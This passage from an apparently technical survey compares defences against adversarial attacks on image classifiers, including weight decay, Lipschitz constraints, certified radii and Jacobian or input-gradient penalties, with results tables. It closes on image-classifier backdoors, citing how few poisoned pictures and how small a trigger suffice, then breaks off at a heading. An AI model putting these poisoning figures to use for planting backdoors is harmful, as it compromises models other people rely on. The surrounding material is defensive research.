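### Halving the weights of a linear classifier

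A more basic problem is that shrinking the weights also shrinks the lead, as with linear classifiers earlier. Take a linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and constant term −5, and an input (3, 1.5). The score is 9 + 6 − 5 = 10. The weights have a norm of 5, so the input is 10/5 = 2 away from the decision boundary. Halving the weights and the constant term halves the score to 5 and the norm to 2.5, so the distance is still 2. The classifier's Lipschitz constant has halved, but an attacker needs the same change to the input as before.

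Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) point out in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* that the same is true of a deep ReLU network without constant terms. Multiplying every weight in ten layers by 0.9 multiplies all the scores by about 0.35 and leaves every predicted class unchanged.

Imposing a Lipschitz limit during training is different from rescaling a finished network. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, compared the two by measuring calibration, or how well a network's confidence matches how often it is right. Rescaling the scores of a finished 1-Lipschitz network worked best with a factor of about 1.85. Among networks trained under different Lipschitz limits, the best limit was about 32. The two numbers would presumably be closer if the limit only rescaled the scores, so it must also affect what the network learns. Weight decay can help only by affecting what the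 network learns.

### Scaling and translation

Galloway and his co-authors explain how this works for logistic regression. If *d*(*x*) is the distance of an input from the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, and the label *y* is +1 or −1, the loss is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-\|w\|\, y\, d(x)}\big)$$

With ‖*w*‖ = 10, a correctly classified input at distance 0.5 from the boundary has a loss of only 0.007, so moving the boundary further away barely reduces it. With ‖*w*‖ = 1, the loss is 0.47 at distance 0.5 and 0.31 at distance 1. Small weights make distance matter even for correctly classified inputs, so the boundary depends on all the data instead of mainly on the few inputs closest to it. Galloway and colleagues call this scaling the loss.

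Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of ε replaces *y d*(*x*) with *y d*(*x*) − ε, which they call translating the data. If ε is larger than most of the distances, nearly all the training inputs count as errors and training can become unstable. Too much weight decay only makes the model underfit. They conclude that weight decay is the sounder method, but their objection to adversarial training is weak at small budgets, which researchers normally use.

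### Results on threes and sevens

They tested this on the 3-against-7 task that Goodfellow and colleagues used, with the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. FGSM is the strongest possible ℓ∞ attack on a linear model, so a weak attack can't explain these results.

| Training | Clean error | Error under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline from Goodfellow and colleagues | 1.6% | 99% |
| ℓ2 weight decay, prepared starting weights | 4% | 59% |
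| ℓ2 weight decay, random starting weights | about 4% | 64% |
| Penalty on absolute weights (ℓ1), random starting weights | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | about 4% | 29% |

Weight decay improved on the baseline by 40 percentage points and reduced clean accuracy by 2.4 points. The prepared starting weights were the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, and using them without further training reduced the error under attack to about 60%. Galloway and his co-authors argue that weight decay would lead to roughly these weights anyway, and the result from random starting weights mostly supports this.

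Adversarial training did much better than weight decay under FGSM, at about the same clean accuracy. Galloway and his co-authors still prefer weight decay because of a second test, in which the attacker could set pixels to white. Changing about 20 of the 784 pixels was enough to reduce the adversarially trained model to chance accuracy. The model with weight decay remained reasonably accurate under both attacks.

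Weight decay strongly favours spreading evidence over many pixels, whereas adversarial training with FGSM does not. Suppose a classifier's lead of 1 comes either from four white pixels with weights of 0.25 or from 100 white pixels with weights of 0.01. The absolute weights add up to 1 in both cases, so an ℓ∞ attacker does equal damage. An attacker who can blacken four pixels removes the whole lead in the first case and 4% of it in the second. Weight decay penalises the squared norm, which is 0.25 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Adversarial training with FGSM depends only on the sum of the absolute weights, which is the same in both.

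The few-pixel test was probably harder on the adversarially trained model, though. Galloway and his co-authors chose the pixels based on the weights of that model and the one with the ℓ1 penalty. The undefended model also did well, which suggests that the chosen pixels were not the ones it was most sensitive to. A fair comparison would have used the worst pixels for each model.

### A small network against a large one on CIFAR-10

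On CIFAR-10, Galloway et al. compared a four-layer network with about 185,000 weights to the adversarially trained network of Madry et al., which has 32 layers and more than 200 times as many weights. The small network was trained with both weight decay and adversarial training, using PGD at 8/255 for the last 200 of its 250 epochs, so the experiment did not compare one method against the other, as the paper's title suggests it did.

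The small network did best when random pixel values in each picture were swapped. With 26% of the values swapped, its accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 31.7% for the large adversarially trained network and 15.4% for a large network without adversarial training. But the small network beat the large adversarially trained one only when more than about 11% of the values were swapped. Random swapping also doesn't search for the most damaging change.

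The advantage nearly disappeared against an attack that does search for the most damaging values. On 100 pictures, an attacker who could change up to 1% of the values succeeded in 28.4% of attempts against the large network and 26.9% against the small one. On ten pictures with a limit of 5%, the success rates were 89% and 88%. These results are respectable for such a small network, but they don't show that weight decay protects against an attacker who changes a few pixels by a lot.

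These results show even less about ℓ∞ attacks. Under PGD, the large network was more accurate at every budget up to about 40/255, five times the usual budget. The small network's accuracy had already fallen to about 15% at 16/255, so both networks were close to chance accuracy by the time the small one became more accurate.

It is more useful to compare the small network with an otherwise identical one without weight decay. At budgets below 16/255, weight decay usually added 3 to 6 points of accuracy under PGD. This is a meaningful gain for an adversarially trained network, though Rice and colleagues found that penalties on the weights did not beat stopping training early. Galloway and colleagues did not test a small network with weight decay alone on CIFAR-10.

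Other evidence for weight decay is indirect. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) proves that weight decay reduces the error of deep linear networks on noisy test data, but the noise is random, not chosen by an attacker. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), stronger weight decay was associated with an earlier drop in the number of linear pieces near the data. Adversarial robustness also tended to improve late in training, when that number fell. This is only a correlation, and the weight decay experiments used a small network on part of MNIST.

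### Penalising the spectral norm instead

Weight decay pulls all of a layer's singular values towards zero, including those that carry useful information. Cisse and colleagues proposed a more selective penalty in *Parseval Networks* (2017):

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$$

This penalty is also a squared Frobenius norm, but it measures how far the matrix is from being orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix's singular values are all 1, so it can change a vector's direction but not its length. With a suitable step size, the penalty alone moves a singular value from 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999 in successive steps, whereas weight decay would move it towards zero. The early evidence that the penalty made networks robust was weak because, according to Galloway and colleagues, it came from single-step attacks.

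Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such a penalty competes with the rest of the loss, so it brings the weights close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee orthogonality. Small errors build up over many layers. If 20 layers each have a spectral norm of 1.05, the product of their norms is about 2.65.

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm, which limits the layer's Lipschitz constant to about 1. A layer with singular values of 3 and 1 then has singular values of 1 and ⅓. If ten such layers have their weaker directions aligned, a signal in that direction shrinks by a factor of about 59,000 and is practically lost. For this reason, most recent designs use layers that are constructed to be orthogonal or nearly so. Some compute the weights from unrestricted parameters using a formula that always gives an orthogonal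 matrix. Others change the optimiser's updates to keep the weights orthogonal. The product of the spectral norms is then 1 at any depth.

In *DREG*, Martnishn (2026) trained small networks with several regularisers and tested them without attackers. On the four datasets he classed as messy, average accuracy was 74.42% with no regulariser, 74.55% with weight decay and 75.30% with spectral normalisation. Both gains are small, and the gain from weight decay is only 0.13 percentage points.

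### Certificates and how large they are

If a classifier's Lipschitz constant is known to be at most *L* in the ℓ2 norm, and its top score exceeds the next by *M*, no change to the input smaller than *M*/(√2 *L*) can alter its answer. This certificate takes almost no extra computation, because *M* comes from the network's ordinary output. Neither gradient masking nor rescaling the scores can inflate the certified radius.

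The lead alone is a poor measure of robustness. Brau and colleagues plotted results for two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a lead of 10.2, which disappeared at a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified distance of about 0.24, which corresponds to a lead of only about 0.34.

A 1-Lipschitz network's robustness certificates can still be useless if its highest class score barely exceeds the others, so training has to widen that gap. A common method subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's score during training, so that the original score has to exceed the others by at least that amount. This resembles the translation that Galloway and colleagues describe.

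*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best certified accuracy in recent work. Its network keeps its matrices orthogonal throughout training and replaces convolutions, which are hard to keep orthogonal, with shifts of the picture's features. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test pictures that the network classifies correctly with a certificate at each ℓ2 distance.

| Network | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
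|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million weights | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million weights | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million, with generated pictures | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million, with generated pictures | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, the larger network did worse at the two larger distances, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. Once they added data, a larger network did better again. On ImageNet, a network with 2 billion weights reached 41.2% at 36/255.

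These percentages are not comparable with the 74 or 75% for adversarial training, because they are guaranteed only for a much smaller attack budget. An ℓ2 distance of 36/255 is about 0.14. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, it allows each value to change by about 0.65 on the 0 to 255 scale, a twelfth of the usual ℓ∞ budget. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change about twelve times larger than the certificate covers. Certified accuracy is also only a lower limit, so the networks' actual accuracy under attack may be higher.

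The certificates can be wrong if the software miscalculates them. According to Brau and colleagues, the usual method of estimating a spectral norm approaches it from below, so stopping early makes the certified distance too large. Rounding causes further errors because the proofs assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) showed that an attacker who controls a network's weights can make even a formally verified certifier issue false certificates for ordinary test images at standard distances.

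## Penalising the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian

Weight decay shrinks each layer separately, and the bound it lowers on the network's steepness is far too loose for a wide, deep network. A more direct method is to penalise the steepness of the whole network at each training image. The Jacobian describes this steepness, with one row per class and one column per input value. Because it covers the network from end to end, it already accounts for layers that undo each other's stretching.

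If an attacker adds a change δ to a picture *x*, the scores *f* move by *J*(*x*)δ, plus terms that shrink with the square of δ. For a small enough change those terms hardly matter, and the movement of the scores is limited by

$$\|J\delta\|_2\ \le\ \|J\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2\ \le\ \|J\|_F\,\|\delta\|_2$$

Training therefore adds the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian to the loss, averaged over the pictures in each training step and multiplied by a strength λ. For a linear classifier the Jacobian is the weight matrix, so the penalty is the same as weight decay, but for a deep network the two differ. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, trained a small network on MNIST and measured the Jacobian's Frobenius norm on test digits. The norm was 32.9 without regularisation, 4.6 with weight decay and 1.1 with the Jacobian penalty, while clean accuracy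 stayed between 98.9% and 99.2%.

As with weight decay, a network can lower the norm just by shrinking all its scores, so the norm matters only relative to the correct class's lead over the other classes.

### From a lead to a distance

Suppose a classifier has two input values and two classes. For one input the scores are 5 and 2, so the lead is 3, and the Jacobian is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\-1&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

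The gradient of the lead is the first row minus the second, which is (3, 4) and has norm 5. An attacker who moves the input directly against this gradient therefore needs a change of size about 3/5 = 0.6 to remove the lead. The change (−0.36, −0.48) has that size, and to first order it brings both scores to 3.8.

With more classes, the attacker can choose whichever wrong class is closest by this calculation. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, derived a lower limit on the resulting estimate *d*:

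$$d\ \ge\ \frac{\text{lead over the runner-up}}{\sqrt2\ \|J(x)\|_F}$$

The limit holds because the squared norm of the difference between two rows is at most twice the sum of their squared norms, and that sum is at most ‖*J*‖²_F. In the example, ‖*J*‖_F is √15, so the limit is 3/(√2 × √15) ≈ 0.55, close to the estimate of 0.6. Minimising cross-entropy tends to increase the lead and the penalty tends to reduce the norm, and both raise the limit.

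The formula has the same form as the certificate for networks with a known Lipschitz constant, but it doesn't guarantee robustness, because the Jacobian's norm is measured at only one point.

### Estimating the norm cheaply

A backward pass computes the gradient of a single number, and each row of the Jacobian is the gradient of a different class score. The exact penalty therefore takes one backward pass per class, or ten for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, which would be far too slow.

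Hoffman and colleagues replaced the exact norm with a random estimate. They combine the *C* scores into one number, using a random vector *v* of length 1 as the weights, and compute the gradient of that number in a single pass. On average, this gives the right answer:

$$\|J\|_F^2\ =\ C\ \mathbb{E}_v\big[\|v^\top J\|_2^2\big]$$

In the two-class example, the vector (1, 0) selects the first row and gives 2 × 5 = 10, and (0, 1) selects the second row and gives 2 × 10 = 20. Their average is 15, which is ‖*J*‖²_F. Any other pair of perpendicular vectors also averages 15, though the individual values can be further apart. For instance, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 give 5 and 25.

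One such estimate is noisy, but training averages over many pictures. With 100 pictures per step and one random vector for each, the error is about a tenth as large as for a single picture. On MNIST, one vector per picture gave nearly the same accuracy and the same Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as without the penalty. The largest increase Hoffman and her co-authors observed was about twofold, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. An earlier paper, *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), also used a random projection without losing accuracy. In its experiments, penalising the derivatives of the scores worked somewhat better than penalising those of the probabilities.

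### Input-gradient and cross-Lipschitz penalties

The input-gradient penalty is older. Drucker and LeCun introduced it in 1992 as "double back-propagation", with the aim of improving accuracy on new data, and Ross and Doshi-Velez used it against adversarial examples in 2017. It penalises the gradient of the loss instead of the gradients of the scores. By the chain rule, the two are related by

$$\nabla_x L = J^\top (p - y)$$

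where *p* is the list of predicted probabilities and *y* has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The input gradient needs only one extra backward pass however many classes there are. But it also shrinks when the network becomes more confident. As Wu and Li (2024) point out in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, the gradient of the loss can be small while the gradient of the model is still large.

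In the example, a lead of 3 gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.047, so the loss gradient has a norm of 0.047 × 5, or about 0.24. If an engineer multiplies both scores by 10, the probability of the wrong class falls to about 10⁻¹³ and the loss gradient almost disappears, but the attacker still needs a change of only 0.6. This rescaling lowers the input-gradient penalty, whereas it raises the Jacobian penalty a hundredfold. Rescaling increases the loss gradient on pictures that the network misclassifies, but an ordinary network often misclassifies almost none of its training set.

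The cross-Lipschitz penalty, which Hein and Andriushchenko proposed in 2017, applies to the difference between every pair of rows. These differences determine the distance to the boundary. If both rows of the example gain an extra (3, 3), they become (5, 4) and (2, 0). The two scores now move together more, but the gradient of their difference is still (3, 4), so the attacker still needs a perturbation of size 0.6. The cross-Lipschitz penalty is unchanged, while ‖*J*‖_F rises to 6.71 and the lower limit drops to 0.32.

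Jakubovitz and Giryes regard the cross-Lipschitz penalty as more expensive because it has *C*(*C* − 1)/2 terms, or 4,950 for a hundred classes. But the sum can be rewritten:

$$\sum_{j<k}\|J_j-J_k\|_2^2\ =\ C\,\|J\|_F^2\ -\ \Big\|\sum_k J_k\Big\|_2^2$$

where *J_k* is the row for class *k*. So the *C* rows are enough to compute it. The formula also shows that the two penalties are nearly the same apart from a factor of *C*. A network can remove the movement that all its scores share by adjusting its last layer, with no effect on its predictions, and the last term then becomes zero.

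### Adding the penalty to a trained network

Jakubovitz and Giryes trained networks in the ordinary way, then continued training with the Jacobian penalty. Applying the penalty from the start gave slightly worse results on MNIST. They used a network with two convolutional layers for MNIST and one with eight for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their penalty is the square root of the sum of the squared norms over the training images, and λ was 0.1 for MNIST, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for CIFAR-100.

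Their main attack was DeepFool, which treats the decision boundaries as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the predicted class changes. They divided the ℓ2 norm of the resulting perturbation by that of the image and averaged the ratios, expressed as percentages, so a higher percentage means the attacker needs a larger perturbation.

| Penalty | MNIST | MNIST, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, with adversarial training | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, with adversarial training |
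|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.67% | 22.38% | 1.21% | 1.23% | 0.61% | 1.23% |
| Input-gradient | 23.43% | 23.49% | 1.43% | 2.17% | 0.76% | 1.45% |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 29.03% | 32.38% | 2.08% | 4.04% | – | – |
| Jacobian | 34.24% | 36.29% | 3.42% | 6.03% | 1.55% | 3.34% |

On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the change that DeepFool needed to fool the network, and adding adversarial training raised it to five times the original. Clean accuracy hardly changed, at 88.79% for the undefended network, 89.16% with the penalty and 88.49% with both defences. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell from 99.08% to 98.44% with the penalty and to 98% with both defences. The cross-Lipschitz penalty has no results for CIFAR-100 because it took too long to run.

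These are large gains, but the comparison with adversarial training is misleading. Adversarial training had almost no effect on CIFAR-10 (1.21% to 1.23%), although it is the defence that has held up best elsewhere. Jakubovitz and Giryes also varied the share of DeepFool examples in each training step on MNIST. The average change was 23.73% with 10% DeepFool examples and 18.74% with 50%, which was lower than for the undefended network. DeepFool stops soon after it crosses the boundary, so training on its examples probably moves the boundary only slightly. Adversarial training with PGD uses the whole budget on every picture.

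The comparison between penalties is also uncertain. Since the Jacobian and cross-Lipschitz penalties are so closely related, the large gap between them on CIFAR-10 may come mainly from how strongly each was weighted or from the square root.

The effect of the penalty depends on its strength, λ, and on the layer it applies to. On CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 increased the change DeepFool needed from 3.42% to 4.83% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.16% to 86.30%. Raising λ to 5 reduced both, to 4.60% and 81.46%. On MNIST, the change DeepFool needed was 34.24% when Jakubovitz and Giryes penalised the Jacobian of the whole network, 28 to 30% when they penalised that of the second-to-last layer, and about 23% one layer earlier. They suggest that the layers after the penalised one can offset the penalty with larger weights.

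Jakubovitz and Giryes also tested two other attacks. Under FGSM, the network with the Jacobian penalty was more accurate than the others on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes one pixel at a time, choosing the most influential. Against JSMA, the Jacobian penalty did best on CIFAR-10 but worse than the input-gradient penalty on MNIST. Jakubovitz and Giryes explain this by the choice of norm. If an attacker changes *n* pixels by an amount *A* each, the ℓ2 norm of the change is *A*√*n*, so a few strongly altered pixels can still fit within a moderate ℓ2 distance. A defence that increases the ℓ2 distance an attack must cover therefore discourages large changes to single pixels much less than its effect on faint changes would suggest.

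They also argue that the penalty flattens the decision boundary and so protects against universal adversarial examples, but they did not test such examples. This argument is weaker because it relies on approximating the second derivatives of the scores by products of first derivatives. Their MNIST network used ReLU, so its second derivatives are zero within each linear region.

### How the penalty relates to adversarial training

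If the loss is roughly linear within the attacker's budget, the largest loss, which adversarial training minimises, has a simple formula. An ℓ∞ attacker moves every input value by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta)\ \approx\ L(x)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute derivatives. For an ℓ2 attacker, the last term is ε times the ℓ2 norm of the gradient. To first order, then, adversarial training is ordinary training with an input-gradient penalty, and the attacker's norm determines which norm to penalise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues wrote the ℓ1 version as a training objective. As Jakubovitz and Giryes summarise their work, they also showed that the gradient grows with the number of input values, and concluded that vulnerability does too.

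Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that one kind of adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the (*p*, *q*) operator norm of the scores' Jacobian at the training data. This kind uses PGD with an ℓp budget and penalises the ℓq distance between the scores for the clean picture and those for the attacked one. The (*p*, *q*) operator norm of a matrix is the largest ℓq change in its output per unit of ℓp change in its input. With *p* = *q* = 2, it is the spectral norm, which is never larger than the Frobenius norm. Penalising the Frobenius norm is therefore a somewhat stricter relative of this kind of adversarial training, and it needs less computation. The equivalence does not directly cover the more usual kind, which minimises the cross-entropy on attacked pictures.

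Wu and Li connect the Jacobian penalty to cross-entropy. For an ℓ2 attacker, they show that the first-order estimate of the worst loss is at most

$$L(x)\ +\ \frac{\epsilon}{2}\ +\ \epsilon\,\|J(x)\|_F^2$$

The estimate rises by at most ε times the norm of the loss gradient. For cross-entropy, this norm is at most √2‖*J*‖_F. Replacing √2‖*J*‖_F with the larger quantity (1 + 2‖*J*‖²_F)/2 gives the bound. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the corresponding penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute entries of the Jacobian.

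The bound can be very loose. In the two-class example, the clean loss is about 0.049. With a budget of 0.1, the worst loss would be about 0.079 if the scores were exactly linear, but the bound is 1.60. Wu and Li acknowledge that the penalty may be too strong and multiply it by an adjustable factor. With a factor below 1, the formula is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

Wu and Li mainly add a theory of generalisation, which concerns whether a small penalised loss on the training pictures implies a small one on new pictures. The difference between the two losses depends on the Rademacher complexity of the set of networks that training can reach. This complexity measures how well some network in the set can match random signs attached to the training pictures. Wu and Li bound it for the ordinary loss and for the Jacobian norm, and conclude that smaller Jacobian norms help with both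 clean and attacked pictures. Their experiments on MNIST support this.

The theory has two limitations. First, it concerns the penalised loss, which approximates the loss under attack only when the first-order expansion is accurate. Second, the set of reachable networks depends on the training data, but the standard theorem requires a set fixed in advance. Wu and Li argue that they can treat the set as fixed for a given dataset, or choose the largest set.

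### Steep slopes away from the data

All of these arguments assume that the slope at the picture is a good guide to the slope nearby, which it may not be. Suppose the lead is 3 and falls by 0.1 per unit of change. The first-order estimate then puts the boundary 30 units away. But if the slope steepens to 50 after a distance of 0.05, the lead reaches zero at a distance of about 0.11. A ReLU network can change slope this abruptly because it is linear within each region and its slope jumps at the border to the next one. The penalty at a training picture measures the slope only in the region that contains the picture.

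In one argument, Jakubovitz and Giryes use the mean value theorem to show that an adversarial example implies a large Jacobian norm somewhere on the line between the original picture and the attacked one. The argument has a gap, because their penalty controls the norm at the original picture, which is only one end of that line.

They also measured the Jacobian's average norm on MNIST digits before and after DeepFool altered them. It rose by 34% in the undefended network, from 0.14 to 0.188, and by 75% in the network with the Jacobian penalty, though only from 0.032 to 0.055. With their version of adversarial training, it barely rose, from 0.141 to 0.143.

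Their attacks, DeepFool and FGSM, don't show how much of the gain would survive a stronger attack. DeepFool finds a change that works but not necessarily the smallest one, so it can overstate how large a change is needed. FGSM takes a single step using the gradient at the original image, which is the gradient that smoothness penalties reduce. They didn't run PGD, which recalculates the gradient many times, and AutoAttack, which also searches without gradients, did not yet exist.

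### A stronger test on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) provided a much harder test in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They penalised the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input, rather than the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. By the formula above, the ℓ1 norm is the right choice against an ℓ∞ attacker. They computed the penalty only on unmodified pictures and used no attack during training.

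They trained a Swin Transformer on ImageNet, starting from an ordinarily trained network, and compared it with adversarial training with three-step PGD. They measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack at three ℓ∞ budgets.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
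| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At the usual ImageNet maximum perturbation of 4/255, the gradient penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and took 63% as long. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy to about 76%. Earlier results for gradient penalties had been inconclusive or much worse than those for adversarial training on large datasets.

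Rodríguez-Muñoz and his co-authors attribute most of the difference to the activation function, the simple function that a layer applies to each of its results. ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, with a jump in between. GELU and SiLU have a similar shape but bend smoothly. To test this, they took a ResNet-50, swapped its activation function, fine-tuned it briefly, and trained it with each defence:

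| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU added about 23 points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty but only one with adversarial training. Reducing the penalty requires a training gradient that captures how the slope changes when a weight changes. ReLU's slope stays constant until a neuron's input crosses zero and then jumps, so the gradient doesn't capture the jump. The slope of a smooth activation changes gradually, so the gradient can capture the change.

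The experiment used one penalty strength, chosen for comparison with adversarial training. Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggest that a weaker penalty may still help a ReLU network. Even in smooth networks, training failed if the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes or started with steps that were too large.

#### Checks for gradient masking

A defence that shrinks gradients could easily have produced these results through masking. Masking occurred in the same study's ordinary ResNet-50, which still classified 0.25% of 10,000 ImageNet pictures correctly under ten-step PGD. AutoAttack fooled the network on all of those pictures. Their loss gradients had an average ℓ1 norm of 0.03, compared with about 3,000 for the other pictures, which had stopped PGD without making the network robust on them.

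Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks on the penalised Swin Transformer:

- They doubled the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, which raised the attacker's success by 0.02 points. Adding further attacks raised it by 0.08.
- They computed adversarial pictures on the adversarially trained network and gave them to the penalised one. Its accuracy was 63.59%, compared with 54% when PGD attacked it directly. If its gradients had been useless, the borrowed pictures would probably have worked better than the direct attack.
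- They raised the budget under 100 steps of PGD and found that accuracy fell smoothly towards zero.

Together with the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack, these checks make it unlikely that masking explains much of the result.

#### The remaining gap

The penalised network was 0.42 points behind adversarial training at 1/255, 1.18 points behind at 2/255 and 4.54 behind at 4/255. This is what one would expect if the penalty controls the slope well at the picture and less well further away. (The adversarially trained network had trained for 4/255, so it might have done better at the smaller budgets with training suited to them.)

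Measurements along the path of an attack support this explanation. At the original pictures, the penalised and adversarially trained networks had the same average ℓ2 gradient norm, 0.31, and almost the same curvature. As the attack moved away from the picture, the gradient and the curvature grew faster in the penalised network. Its loss was also less linear within the budget, and the average error of a linear approximation was about 2.3 times as large as for adversarial training. Both networks were still far smoother than the ordinary one.

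The gap was similar on CIFAR-10. With the penalty, a ResNet-18 variant reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 77.74% on clean images. With three-step adversarial training, it reached 42.05% and 69.81%. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts gave the penalised network 46.66%, about seven points more than AutoAttack, and overstated the adversarially trained network's robustness by nearly as much. Both AutoAttack results are far below the 74 or 75% of the best adversarially trained networks, which are much larger and use far more training data. Nobody appears to have tested whether a gradient penalty would match adversarial training at that scale.

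Robustness depends on more than the size of the gradient. Gradients of robust networks tend to be largest along the edges of objects, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and his co-authors trained another network to match its score gradients to the edges in each picture, without penalising their size. It reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack and 76.80% on clean images. Its accuracy under attack is well below that of the network trained with the gradient penalty, but an ordinary network scores zero.

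### Penalising the most influential input value

Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, return to the Jacobian of the scores but use a different norm. They take the ℓ2 norm of each input value's effects on all the scores and penalise the largest. In the two-class example, the columns (2, −1) and (1, −3) have norms of 2.24 and 3.16, so the penalty would use 3.16, whereas the spectral norm is 3.62 and the Frobenius norm is 3.87. They call their norm the two-to-infinity norm because they write the Jacobian with inputs as rows rather than columns.

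Finding the most influential of thousands of input values is harder than estimating a sum. An older iterative method can settle on the wrong one. For the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, it returns 1 instead of 2 about 30% of the time. Tsyganov and colleagues use random vectors of +1 and −1 to estimate the squared norms for all input values at once, then compute the exact norm for the value with the largest estimate. In their image experiments, each estimate used five matrix products, four of them in parallel, compared with one for the Frobenius penalty. Updating the penalty once every 50 training steps still improved clean accuracy and added almost no time.

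They trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and attacked it with two-step PGD, using perturbations with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 2/255.

| Penalty | CIFAR-100, under PGD | TinyImageNet, under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 20.2% |
| Frobenius norm | 13.3% | 20.7% |
| Two-to-infinity norm | 14.5% | 23.4% |

The new penalty did best on both datasets, and its gains of about three points exceed the variation between runs. But the attack was very weak, with two steps and a quarter of the usual CIFAR budget. Under FGSM, the only other attack, the Frobenius penalty slightly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 24.4% to 23.5%. A full AutoAttack run could well remove gains of this size.

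The attack also doesn't suit the penalty. The norm limits how far the scores can move per unit of ℓ1 change, meaning the sum of the absolute changes to all input values. Roth and his co-authors showed that penalising it corresponds to adversarial training against an attacker with an ℓ1 budget. A change of 2/255 to every value of a CIFAR picture has an ℓ1 size of about 24, so the limit is weak against an attacker who makes that change. It is much tighter against one who changes a single value by its full range, an ℓ1 change of 1. Tsyganov and his co-authors did not test their image classifiers against attacks on a few pixels.

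## Input-gradient penalties against pixel backdoors

A smoothness penalty is a natural defence to try against a pixel backdoor, because the trigger changes the input very little and the output a great deal. The network's scores must therefore change steeply somewhere between the clean picture and the triggered one. An input-gradient penalty penalises steep slopes, at least at the training pictures.

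### How little an attacker needs

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted backdoors in an MNIST classifier that had 99.5% accuracy without one. Their smallest trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every normal digit. They ran 90 attacks, one for each ordered pair of digits. In each, the network output the attacker's chosen digit on at least 99.9% of triggered pictures, and its error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 points. In a harder attack, the trigger had to make the network output the digit one above the one shown, and this worked on more than 99% of pictures. The attacks still succeeded when triggered pictures made up only 10% of the training set.

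On CIFAR-10, an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning about 0.5% of the training set. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, added 250 triggered pictures to one class, or 5% of that class. The trigger was a single pixel, a small X or a small L. Across 18 such attacks on a residual network, the success rate ranged from 74.2% to 99.8%, with a median of about 97%. With 500 poisoned pictures, the lowest rate was 89.8%. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed between 92% and 93.3%, compared with 92.67% for a network trained on clean data.

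A pixel backdoor can work with fewer than 250 poisoned pictures. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) used a one-pixel trigger and 125 poisoned pictures, and the attack succeeded 63% of the time. It stopped working at around 64 poisoned pictures.

### Spectral signatures

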